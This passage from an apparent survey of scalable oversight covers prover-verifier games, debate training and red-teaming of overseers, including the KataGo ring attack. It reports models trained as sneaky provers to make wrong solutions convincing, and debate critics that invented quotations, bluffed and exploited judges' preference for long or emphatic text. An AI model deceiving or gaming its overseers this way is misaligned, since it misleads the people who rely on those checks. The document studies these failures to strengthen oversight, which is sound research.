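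Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove that the game's equilibria no longer match sound verifiers once the restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed. They restore the match by letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds and by basing both models' losses on the worst case. They use the worst case because a verifier that is always fooled on 1% of problems has a low average loss but isn't sound.

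Hammond and Adam-Day tested several such games on Python programs, half of which contained a planted bug, with GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The best games raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over that of a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier trained only on its own correct verdicts, which reinforced an early tendency to reject programs. When they replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, its accuracy rose sharply, while that of the verifiers in the games changed little.

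### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) extended the game from yes-or-no claims to worked solutions of grade-school math problems. A single prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. It should convince the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

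Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the right answer to problem $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. For a helpful prover $h$, the two properties become

$$\text{completeness: } c(x,h(x))=v(x,h(x))=1 \text{ for every } x,$$

$$\text{soundness: } c(x,s(x))=0 \Rightarrow v(x,s(x))=0 \text{ for every } x \text{ and every sneaky prover } s.$$

The reward must always be higher for a solution that fits the prover's assigned role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must be higher for the more convincing one. Theorem 1 states that, under these conditions, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to an equilibrium that the verifier leads.

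The theorem assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. The proof needs this because if the verifier gave a positive score to some wrong solution, an unrestricted sneaky prover could switch to it and earn more, so the game would not be at equilibrium. A real language model may never find that wrong solution, so training can protect the verifier only against mistakes that its prover manages to produce. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, although the method is meant for verifiers much weaker than the prover.

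The reward model that Juneja and colleagues trained against a deceptive generator has a blind spot of this kind. It accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series that doesn't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where it doesn't hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced errors about a theorem's preconditions, so the reward model had little chance to learn to catch them.

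### A round of training

Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover and verifier on separate halves of their problem set, so the prover always faced a verifier that hadn't trained on the same problems. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

At the start of each round, the verifier restarts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. It trains on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Only this mixture changes from one round to the next, and keeping old solutions in it should prevent the cycling seen in GANs. The prover then restarts from its original weights and trains in both roles against the new verifier by reinforcement learning.

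Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover. The signed reward first subtracts the average score of the group. Solutions at or below average get −1, whether or not they fit the role. Solutions above average gain their score if they fit the role and lose it if they don't. The gated reward is the verifier's raw score if the solution fits the role and −2 otherwise. The last reward is the raw score alone, whatever the role. For four solutions with an average score of 0.5, the rewards would be:

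| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed: helpful / sneaky | Gated: helpful / sneaky | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and very convincing | 2 | 1.5 / −1.5 | 2 / −2 | 2 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 1 | −0.5 / 0.5 | −2 / 1 | 1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0 | −1 / −1 | 0 / −2 | 0 |
| Obviously wrong | −1 | −1 / −1 | −2 / −1 | −1 |

The signed reward worked best, even though it breaks the theorem's conditions by giving a helpful prover more for a convincing wrong solution (−0.5) than for an unconvincing correct one (−1). Under the gated reward, which meets the conditions apart from differences in score range, the two prover roles quickly settled into different styles, so a verifier could predict correctness from style without looking for errors. To check for this difference, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. Under the signed reward,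 it was almost perfect at the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last, whereas the roles stayed easy to distinguish under the gated reward.

Kirchner and colleagues call training on the score alone "iterative Goodharting", which amounts to repeatedly exploiting a fixed judge and then retraining it. Each round continues until the prover's accuracy falls below 20%, and the next verifier is trained on solutions collected throughout the run. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, but they didn't always become more robust to provers trained on the other two rewards.

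### How robust the verifier became

Under the signed reward, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in later rounds to make its wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. This may have happened only because the two roles shared weights, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, using each of the three rewards. These attacks also generally took longer against later verifiers. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable by two of the three attacks until the fifth and last round.

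These attacks directly measure robustness under optimization, but they cover only three strategies and a limited number of steps, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no exploit exists.

Juneja and colleagues tested their finished reward model differently, by using it to train a new problem solver. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on a set of competition problems when trained with this reward, compared with 80.0% when its reward depended only on the final answer. In this run, at least, training against the reward model improved the solver's real accuracy instead of teaching it to exploit the reward model's errors.

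The results depended on the relative size of the two models. When the verifier had 10⁻⁴ times the prover's compute, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated, with one answering a question about a father's age with "385 dollars". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and its provers were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. But they had tuned the mixture of old solutions only for the 10⁻³ verifier, so a poorly tuned mixture could also explain both failures.

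The sneaky solutions that did succeed became subtler. One from a late round calculates how many gallons of paint are needed to cover 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. Its only mistake is in the division, where it gets 3.25 instead of 2.875 and so rounds up to four gallons instead of three. GPT-4's ratings of short passages showed the same pattern across many solutions, with the average passage improving while the worst one stayed very bad.

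### What happened to human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. In their main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems.

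Contractors also became less accurate on sneaky solutions, but that result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten people, who had one minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline. The two findings are often cited together as evidence that people can also check the solutions a small model can check, but only the finding about helpful solutions is reasonably secure.

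If the pilot result is right, the procedure also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. Kirchner and colleagues think the model could help train critics, much as bugs planted by contractors did at OpenAI. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful models to be persuasive could lead to the manipulation of people.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover solely on whether its final answer was correct. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote text that contractors struggled to follow. The helpful prover stayed readable but solved fewer problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only on correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Kirchner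 and colleagues thought they might have overestimated it, because their prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution.

Kim and Lee use separate models to solve a problem and to present the solution to the verifier. They first train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's work for the verifier. In its faithful role the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it must argue for a wrong one. Completeness in this setup requires only that the verifier accepts the translation when the solver is right, so the game doesn't push the solver toward easier methods. Test accuracy was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% after translation, and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game.

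That comparison exaggerates the benefit. The 22.3% comes from a modified, smaller version of the 2024 procedure, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that its prover may have done badly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The close match between 57.0% and 56.9% is more convincing, but it shows only that the translator copies answers reliably.

It is much less clear whether the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. One of their samples concerns a library that lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translation works out 42 and 126, then gives the total as 168. The sneaky translation contains the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Neither shows the addition, which is the step that would distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

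The reward also gives the translator little reason to reveal the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores below average earns −2, while one that scores slightly above average earns just under 0. A better design might reward the translator for making a wrong answer look as weak as it is.

More recent models show some sign of a legibility tax without any such game. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's correct reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, this rate had a correlation of −0.39 with the stronger model's own accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for how useful its reasoning was to weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was also among the most accurate, so a capable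 model can be legible. The models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that training for accuracy caused the difference. The study also tested only correct reasoning, whereas an overseer has to recognize errors.

### The need for correct answers

Someone has to know which answers are right, both to train the verifier and to reward the sneaky prover only for wrong ones. Bottman and Oblomkov distinguish these games from their own method on this point, noting that the verifiers learn from ground-truth labels. The need for labels is the main objection to using prover-verifier games for oversight. Developers can't run the game without them, and if they have them, they can reward the generator for correct answers directly. The game still offers more readable solutions and a verifier for new problems of the same kind, but these are smaller benefits than oversight of work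 nobody can grade.

Developers could train the verifier on subjects where labels exist and hope that its skill carries over to others. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this but couldn't test it because they used only one dataset. Juneja and colleagues tried their mathematics reward model on college science problems, where four solvers scored 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher with it than with the reward model from ReST-MCTS. But with the smallest solver, a prompting method without a trained reward model scored 47.6%, higher than with either reward model (theirs scored 43.2%).

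Transfer probably also requires the verifier to know something about the new subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which studied dialogues between models not trained for the task, reports that the verifier's verdicts separated good answers from bad ones in physics and chemistry. Its verdicts were near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, because it lacked the necessary knowledge. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers that the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended on graduate-level science questions, and 9.1% when Sonnet was told that its opponent was a smaller model. These low rates are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about provers trained against their verifier, because Sonnet was only prompted to defend the answers.

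Software can also produce the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The method translates each step of an ordinary written proof into Lean, separates mathematical errors from syntax errors, and trains a verifier on the original text with the resulting labels. On four of five benchmarks, this verifier beat one trained on human labels, by 9 to 14 points on three of them. The labels could probably support a prover-verifier game for mathematical proofs, but they don't help with subjects that nobody can formalize.

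*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids labels by combining the scores of several imperfect verifiers and correcting for their tendency to make the same errors. This usually matched or beat methods that had some labels at choosing among candidate answers. A sneaky prover would be a harder test, because training would reward it for finding errors that all the verifiers share.

A more radical reply is to design the verifier mathematically instead of training it. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) consider a task written as a fixed procedure that calls on human judgment many times. Suppose the procedure's result stays the same if up to 1% of the judgments change. The prover states every judgment, and a separate check confirms that these judgments lead to the result the prover claims. If that result is wrong, more than 1% of the stated judgments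 must be wrong, so a person who checks 300 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding an error.

A dishonest prover might adapt its answers as it learns which judgments the person is checking. Because the prover is a model running on the verifier's machine, the verifier can reset it to a saved state before each question, so no answer can depend on earlier questions. In a test that used an image classifier in place of the human judge, the verifier needed a median of about 76 judgments, while carrying out the largest procedure directly took about 67 million.

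This protocol needs no labeled training set and doesn't assume an honest prover, but it fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier can't reset. It also excludes tasks in which a single judgment decides the result. Reviewing the file-opening program is one of them, because the faulty prefix check alone makes it insecure.

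## Debate: rewarding a critic for refuting the generator

Debate is for tasks where nobody knows which answers are correct, so prover-verifier games can't be used. A generator answers a question, a critic argues that the answer is wrong, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the judge votes eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of votes it wins, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

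Debate is a constant-sum game because the two rewards add up to 1, so one side can gain only what the other loses. This removes the most obvious incentive for collusion. It also guards against the empty solution loop, where a model writes worthless programs because they are easy to judge. If the same model plays both sides, an obviously wrong answer raises its reward as critic by as much as it lowers its reward as generator, so the model gains nothing overall by writing one.

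A critic can also make the judge's work easier, because checking a specific complaint is easier than finding a flaw. For example, if the critic names `/safedir_old/passwords` as a path that the generator's prefix check wrongly accepts, the generator can deny this, but it would then have to explain why a path beginning with `/safedir` fails a check for that prefix.

### The hope behind debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this kind of training. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

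In one example, Alice overstates how many primes there are below a billion. The rules require her to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks it. They then split that half in the same way. After about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The judge could not have counted all the primes directly.

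Irving and colleagues generalize this with a result from complexity theory. A judge that can only run quick checks on a proposed answer can handle the problems in the class NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem assumes a judge that always decides the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work for judges above some threshold of ability, but left open whether humans reach it. A judge below the threshold may favor whatever it already believes, or whichever side sounds more confident. Training then rewards debaters for being persuasive, and the rules of debate do not correct this.

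The debate proposal's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six randomly chosen pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post about the proposal, suggests the honest player did well because an image usually has more pixels that support the truth than support a lie. But the honest player won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance.

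Most later experiments lack two features of this game. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, whereas a critic that writes text can make things up. Irving and colleagues also wanted both debaters to be free to defend the same answer, so that neither would have to lie. A critic that earns $1-r$ doesn't have that option, so when the generator is right, the critic can earn reward only by misleading the judge.

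### A weaker judge that stays accurate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about short stories. The judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted, so part of the benefit of debate may have come from the debaters finding evidence for the judge. Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem, so their debaters had no private information and could help only by reasoning better than the judge.

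The researchers used the same competition mathematics and the same frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as in their baseline without a critic. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both generator and critic under different prompts, and the two roles shared weights, so every update changed both. Each player could reason privately before writing its visible text. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the generator at the start of training, but the generator soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run where they trained directly on those answers.

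To measure how well the judge was doing, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts a share $u$ of the correct solutions and a share $w$ of the wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of all solutions that are correct and $q$ is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts, the coefficient is

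$$\text{MCC}=(u-w)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

When most solutions are correct, a judge can accept almost every wrong one and still have fairly high accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct and 25 are wrong. A judge that accepts 74 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones is 75% accurate, and so is a judge that accepts 55 correct solutions and 5 wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient is 0.08 for the first judge and 0.47 for the second.

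The coefficient fell steadily without a critic, as the generator learned to exploit the judge, but stayed stable for much longer with one. Held-out accuracy peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap to the answer key.

The two-point gain is less certain than it looks. It comes from four debate runs with different prompts or word limits and three runs without a critic. The answer-key figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

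The judge's stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks. In the runs without a critic, reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so a developer would have seen no reason to stop training and would have reached 72.6% only by luck. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, so when training stopped mattered much less.

Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate had this effect. They played earlier and later versions of the critic and generator against each other, and the results suggest that the critic stopped improving about 25% of the way through training and the generator about 40% of the way through. They saw no clear sign of the cycling that can occur in GANs.

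### Critics that exploit the judge

These results required a limit of 50 to 150 words on the critic's visible text, with a penalty for exceeding it. Without the limit, critiques in preliminary runs grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favored long text. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They think players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

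A critic that always wins is a problem because the generator learns from the difference in reward between its right and wrong solutions. Suppose right solutions win 80% of the votes and wrong ones 30%. A critic that exposes real errors might cut the wrong solutions' share to 10%, widening the difference. A critic that bluffs equally well against right and wrong solutions might cut both shares to 5%, and the reward would then no longer favor right solutions.

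The critic also has the advantage of going second, because it can choose an objection to suit the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will withstand any objection. A word limit reduces this advantage without making the critic more honest. With a 150-word limit, critics used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although the generator's accuracy held up. The limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle mathematical error to a weaker judge.

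Critics behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critics often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The judge could have checked the quotations against the solution it was given, but the false claims easily swayed it.

Letting the generator reply to the critique kept this weaker judge's verdicts accurate for longer, and the generator nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the standard judge and no reply. The replies also contained capital letters and accusations. With the standard judge, adding a reply did not help.

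Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney. They would deploy only the generator's first answer, so they are willing to let the critic lie as long as the answers become more correct. This assumes that dishonesty learned in the critic's role stays there. But in their experiments both roles shared weights, so each reward for an invented quotation also changed the model that a developer would deploy. They measured whether its answers were correct and left deception to future work, so it isn't known whether the dishonesty spread to the generator's role. They also suggest running full debates after deployment to catch bad behavior, but a critic that bluffs about good and bad answers alike would be much less useful there.

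### Instructions against incentives

Kenton and colleagues first tried asking the critic to be honest, with a prompt that told it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only errors that affected the answer. Another prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Both prompts led to the same mix of valid objections to skipped steps and quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

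The reward could also override an instruction to mislead. When a prompt told the generator to give wrong final answers, it did so at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Wrong answers lost votes, so training removed this behavior, and peak accuracy was close to that of a generator with the normal prompt.

An instruction to mislead had a more lasting effect on the critic. With the weakened judge, a critic told to push for the wrong verdict was still inventing arithmetic errors late in training. The judge did worse than with an ordinary critic, although the generator's accuracy improved about as much. The difference makes sense, because training removed dishonesty only where it reduced reward, and inventing flaws wins votes for a critic. Kenton and colleagues describe these prompts as a relatively mild test, and a model that had learned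 to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

To find out what the critic could do when rewarded for the truth, the researchers froze the generator and trained the critic with the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved slowly when it earned reward only if the judge reached the correct verdict. It could learn to recognize errors but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

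This is a problem for the original hope, which depends on a judge that can follow a refutation. The task may have made the judge's job harder than necessary, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. Even if a critic showed that a step was invalid, the judge would still have to work out the answer for itself, since a flawed derivation sometimes ends in the right number.

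### A concurrent study with a different result

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained debaters in a similar way and found that the judge got worse. They used Qwen3-30B for both debaters and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the generator replied and the critic spoke again.

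Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both forms of debate ended with accuracy between that of training on the judge's verdict alone and that of training on the answer key. But in the longer form, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. It had also learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last turn, when the generator could no longer answer.

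Generators can improve even under a judge like this. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most good work, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average. Wells and colleagues give a similar explanation. The generator can therefore become more accurate for a while even as the judge becomes less accurate, though the generator has less to learn from as the two acceptance rates converge.

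| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Starting model's room to improve | Considerable, in both solving and criticizing | Little, until a cap on length weakened it |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words |
| Last speaker | Critic, in the main runs | Critic |
| Generator's accuracy | Rises, then holds | Rises |
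| Judge's accuracy | Mostly stable | Falls sharply in the longer debates |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. If a critic has little left to learn about finding errors, it can increase its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. Part of the improvement in accuracy may have come from learning to finish within the 768-token limit.

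Going last can't by itself explain the difference between the Qwen and Gemini results, because the critic also went last in the main Gemini runs. The limit on how much the critic can write seems at least as important. Critics in the Qwen experiment had about four times as much space as the highest limit in the Gemini experiment allowed, and when Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, they saw the same kind of exploitation. The strength of the judge also matters. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as the judge, it too rejected more correct solutions over time, but the change was slower and less extreme.

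Wells and colleagues caution against overinterpreting their accuracy gains, because each curve comes from a single random seed and they put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. They have stronger evidence for the exploitation, which they saw with both judges and in the transcripts. They suggest penalizing the critic for objections the generator shows to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether such changes would make debate robust or only lead to subtler failures.

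### When a critic helps the judge

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without any training. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from colored grids. In the comparison condition, the generator defended its own answer without a critic.

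The table shows how much a critic changed the judge's macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checks, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
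| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, even though the debater solved more problems than the judge in every pair. The judges in those two pairs also began to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because both problems occurred in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to support a general rule. The gain from debate also depends on the prompt. For the larger Qwen pair, a simpler prompt reduced it from 14.0 points to 7.3.

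Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and its rate of rejecting right answers barely changed. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it. Nearly all of the gain came from the first critique, and further speeches changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts.

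These critics had no reward to pursue, and they could agree with the generator. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about this work, objected that this was just a grader with extra steps. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their form of debate isn't adversarial and said they wanted to test it under optimization pressure. Their results, like static accuracy, therefore don't show how well the method holds up under that pressure. A critic that beats the judge at classification could still learn to bluff once bluffing is rewarded, as the Gemini critics did.

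### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, applied optimization pressure through selection. For each question they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker open model then estimated the probability $J(a,c)$ that solution $a$ is correct after reading critique $c$. With unlimited selection on both sides, the procedure would choose the solution that achieves

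$$\max_a\,\min_c\,J(a,c),$$

the one that does best against its most damaging critique. The researchers could vary the pressure on each side separately by changing how many samples it could choose from.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. But picking the most damaging of ten critiques worked no better than using an ordinary one, within the margin of error. The same was true on grid puzzles and formal proofs. Letting the generator reply helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

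An ordinary critique may often be enough to rank the solutions correctly. Suppose that without a critique, the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.7. A typical critique might lower these scores to 0.4 and 0.65, and the worst critique to 0.1 and 0.5. The judge prefers the right solution in both cases, so the harsher critique doesn't change the ranking. In a follow-up, Gould and colleagues found that extra critiques did help, mostly when they averaged the judge's scores over all the critiques instead of using only the most damaging one.

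One of their examples shows that a critique can win despite a wrong calculation. The problem asks for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting at the center. The generator's formula was wrong, but the judge still gave it 0.59 after a weak critique. A stronger critique brought the score to zero by considering two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6 and the critique claimed the correct answer is 4. It is actually 5. The first move reaches one tip, and each later attempt takes two moves (back to the center and out again) and reaches the other tip half the time, for an average of $1+2\times2=5$. Gould and colleagues count this as a successful counterexample, and the input does expose the formula's error. But the judge accepted the critique's wrong answer, and a similar mistake could have led it to reject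 a correct formula.

They don't conclude that training a critic is pointless, because their samples were too small to detect a modest benefit and the selection may have been too weak to produce one. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic alongside the generator, and report that in preliminary runs a frozen critic did no better than no critic. They give no figures for those runs, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

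The two findings may be compatible, because selection treats each question separately, while a generator in training can learn one trick and use it on every question. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. A frozen critic and a frozen judge also amount to a single fixed judge, which may hold up when the generator only chooses among 20 solutions but fail over a long training run.

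## Red-teaming as a measure of an overseer

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail. Developers use it to find an overseer's weaknesses before a generator does. The searcher can be a person, a program, or a model trained for the job, like the sneaky provers in prover-verifier games.

Red-teaming gives strong evidence when it finds a failure, because anyone can check that failure. If it finds none, it shows only that this search, at this level of effort, found nothing. Suppose contractors need 26 minutes on average to find an input that fools a classifier, and their finds arrive at random. A ten-minute search would then find nothing 68% of the time, and an hour-long search would find nothing about 10% of the time. A developer who paid for ten minutes would probably call the classifier robust, even though one contractor could fool it about nine times in four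 hours.

### Average and worst-case error

An overseer's average error is the share of inputs it gets wrong in ordinary use. Its worst-case error is the share it gets wrong when someone else chooses the inputs. For a monitor, let $m(x)$ be 1 if it misses the misbehavior in transcript $x$ and 0 if it catches it, and let $A$ be the set of changes an attacker could make to a transcript without removing the misbehavior. Then

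$$\text{average}=\mathbb{E}_x[m(x)],\qquad \text{worst case}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in A} m(a(x))\Big].$$

A red team tries only some of the changes in $A$, so the miss rate it measures can't exceed the worst case and may be far below it.

The two errors can be very different. A reviewer might always catch the faulty `/safedir` prefix check unless the program contains one particular odd comment. If that comment appears in one ordinary program in a million, the average error is practically zero, but an attacker who knows the comment can get every faulty program approved by adding it. Random testing could easily miss this weakness. If the reviewer catches the fault in all of 3,000 randomly chosen programs, a developer can be 95% confident that its average miss rate is below about 0.1% without learning that the comment defeats it.

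Whether an overseer's average or worst-case error matters more depends on its job. When a reviewer checks code for honest mistakes and the generator never learns its verdicts, the average mostly matters. When a judge's scores serve as a reward, its errors will be much closer to the worst case, because training pushes the generator toward whatever the judge overrates.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

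Go, the board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them, is a good test of whether a very capable system can still have easily exploited weaknesses. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is already adversarial.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

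They then repeated the attack against the patched program, and the new adversary learned a quite different strategy. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Amateurs can beat this adversary, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups. Although KataGo isn't an overseer, part of its network estimates who is winning, and those estimates fail on positions that a novice could learn to handle. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the exploit by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

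KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. For one, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from the old architecture. The table gives win rates from both studies, plus the 27% from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the later study. Search is roughly the number of possible positions the defending program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 for the December 2023 version.

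| Defending program | Adversary | Search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defense | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defense | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
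| December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, more such training | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
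| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

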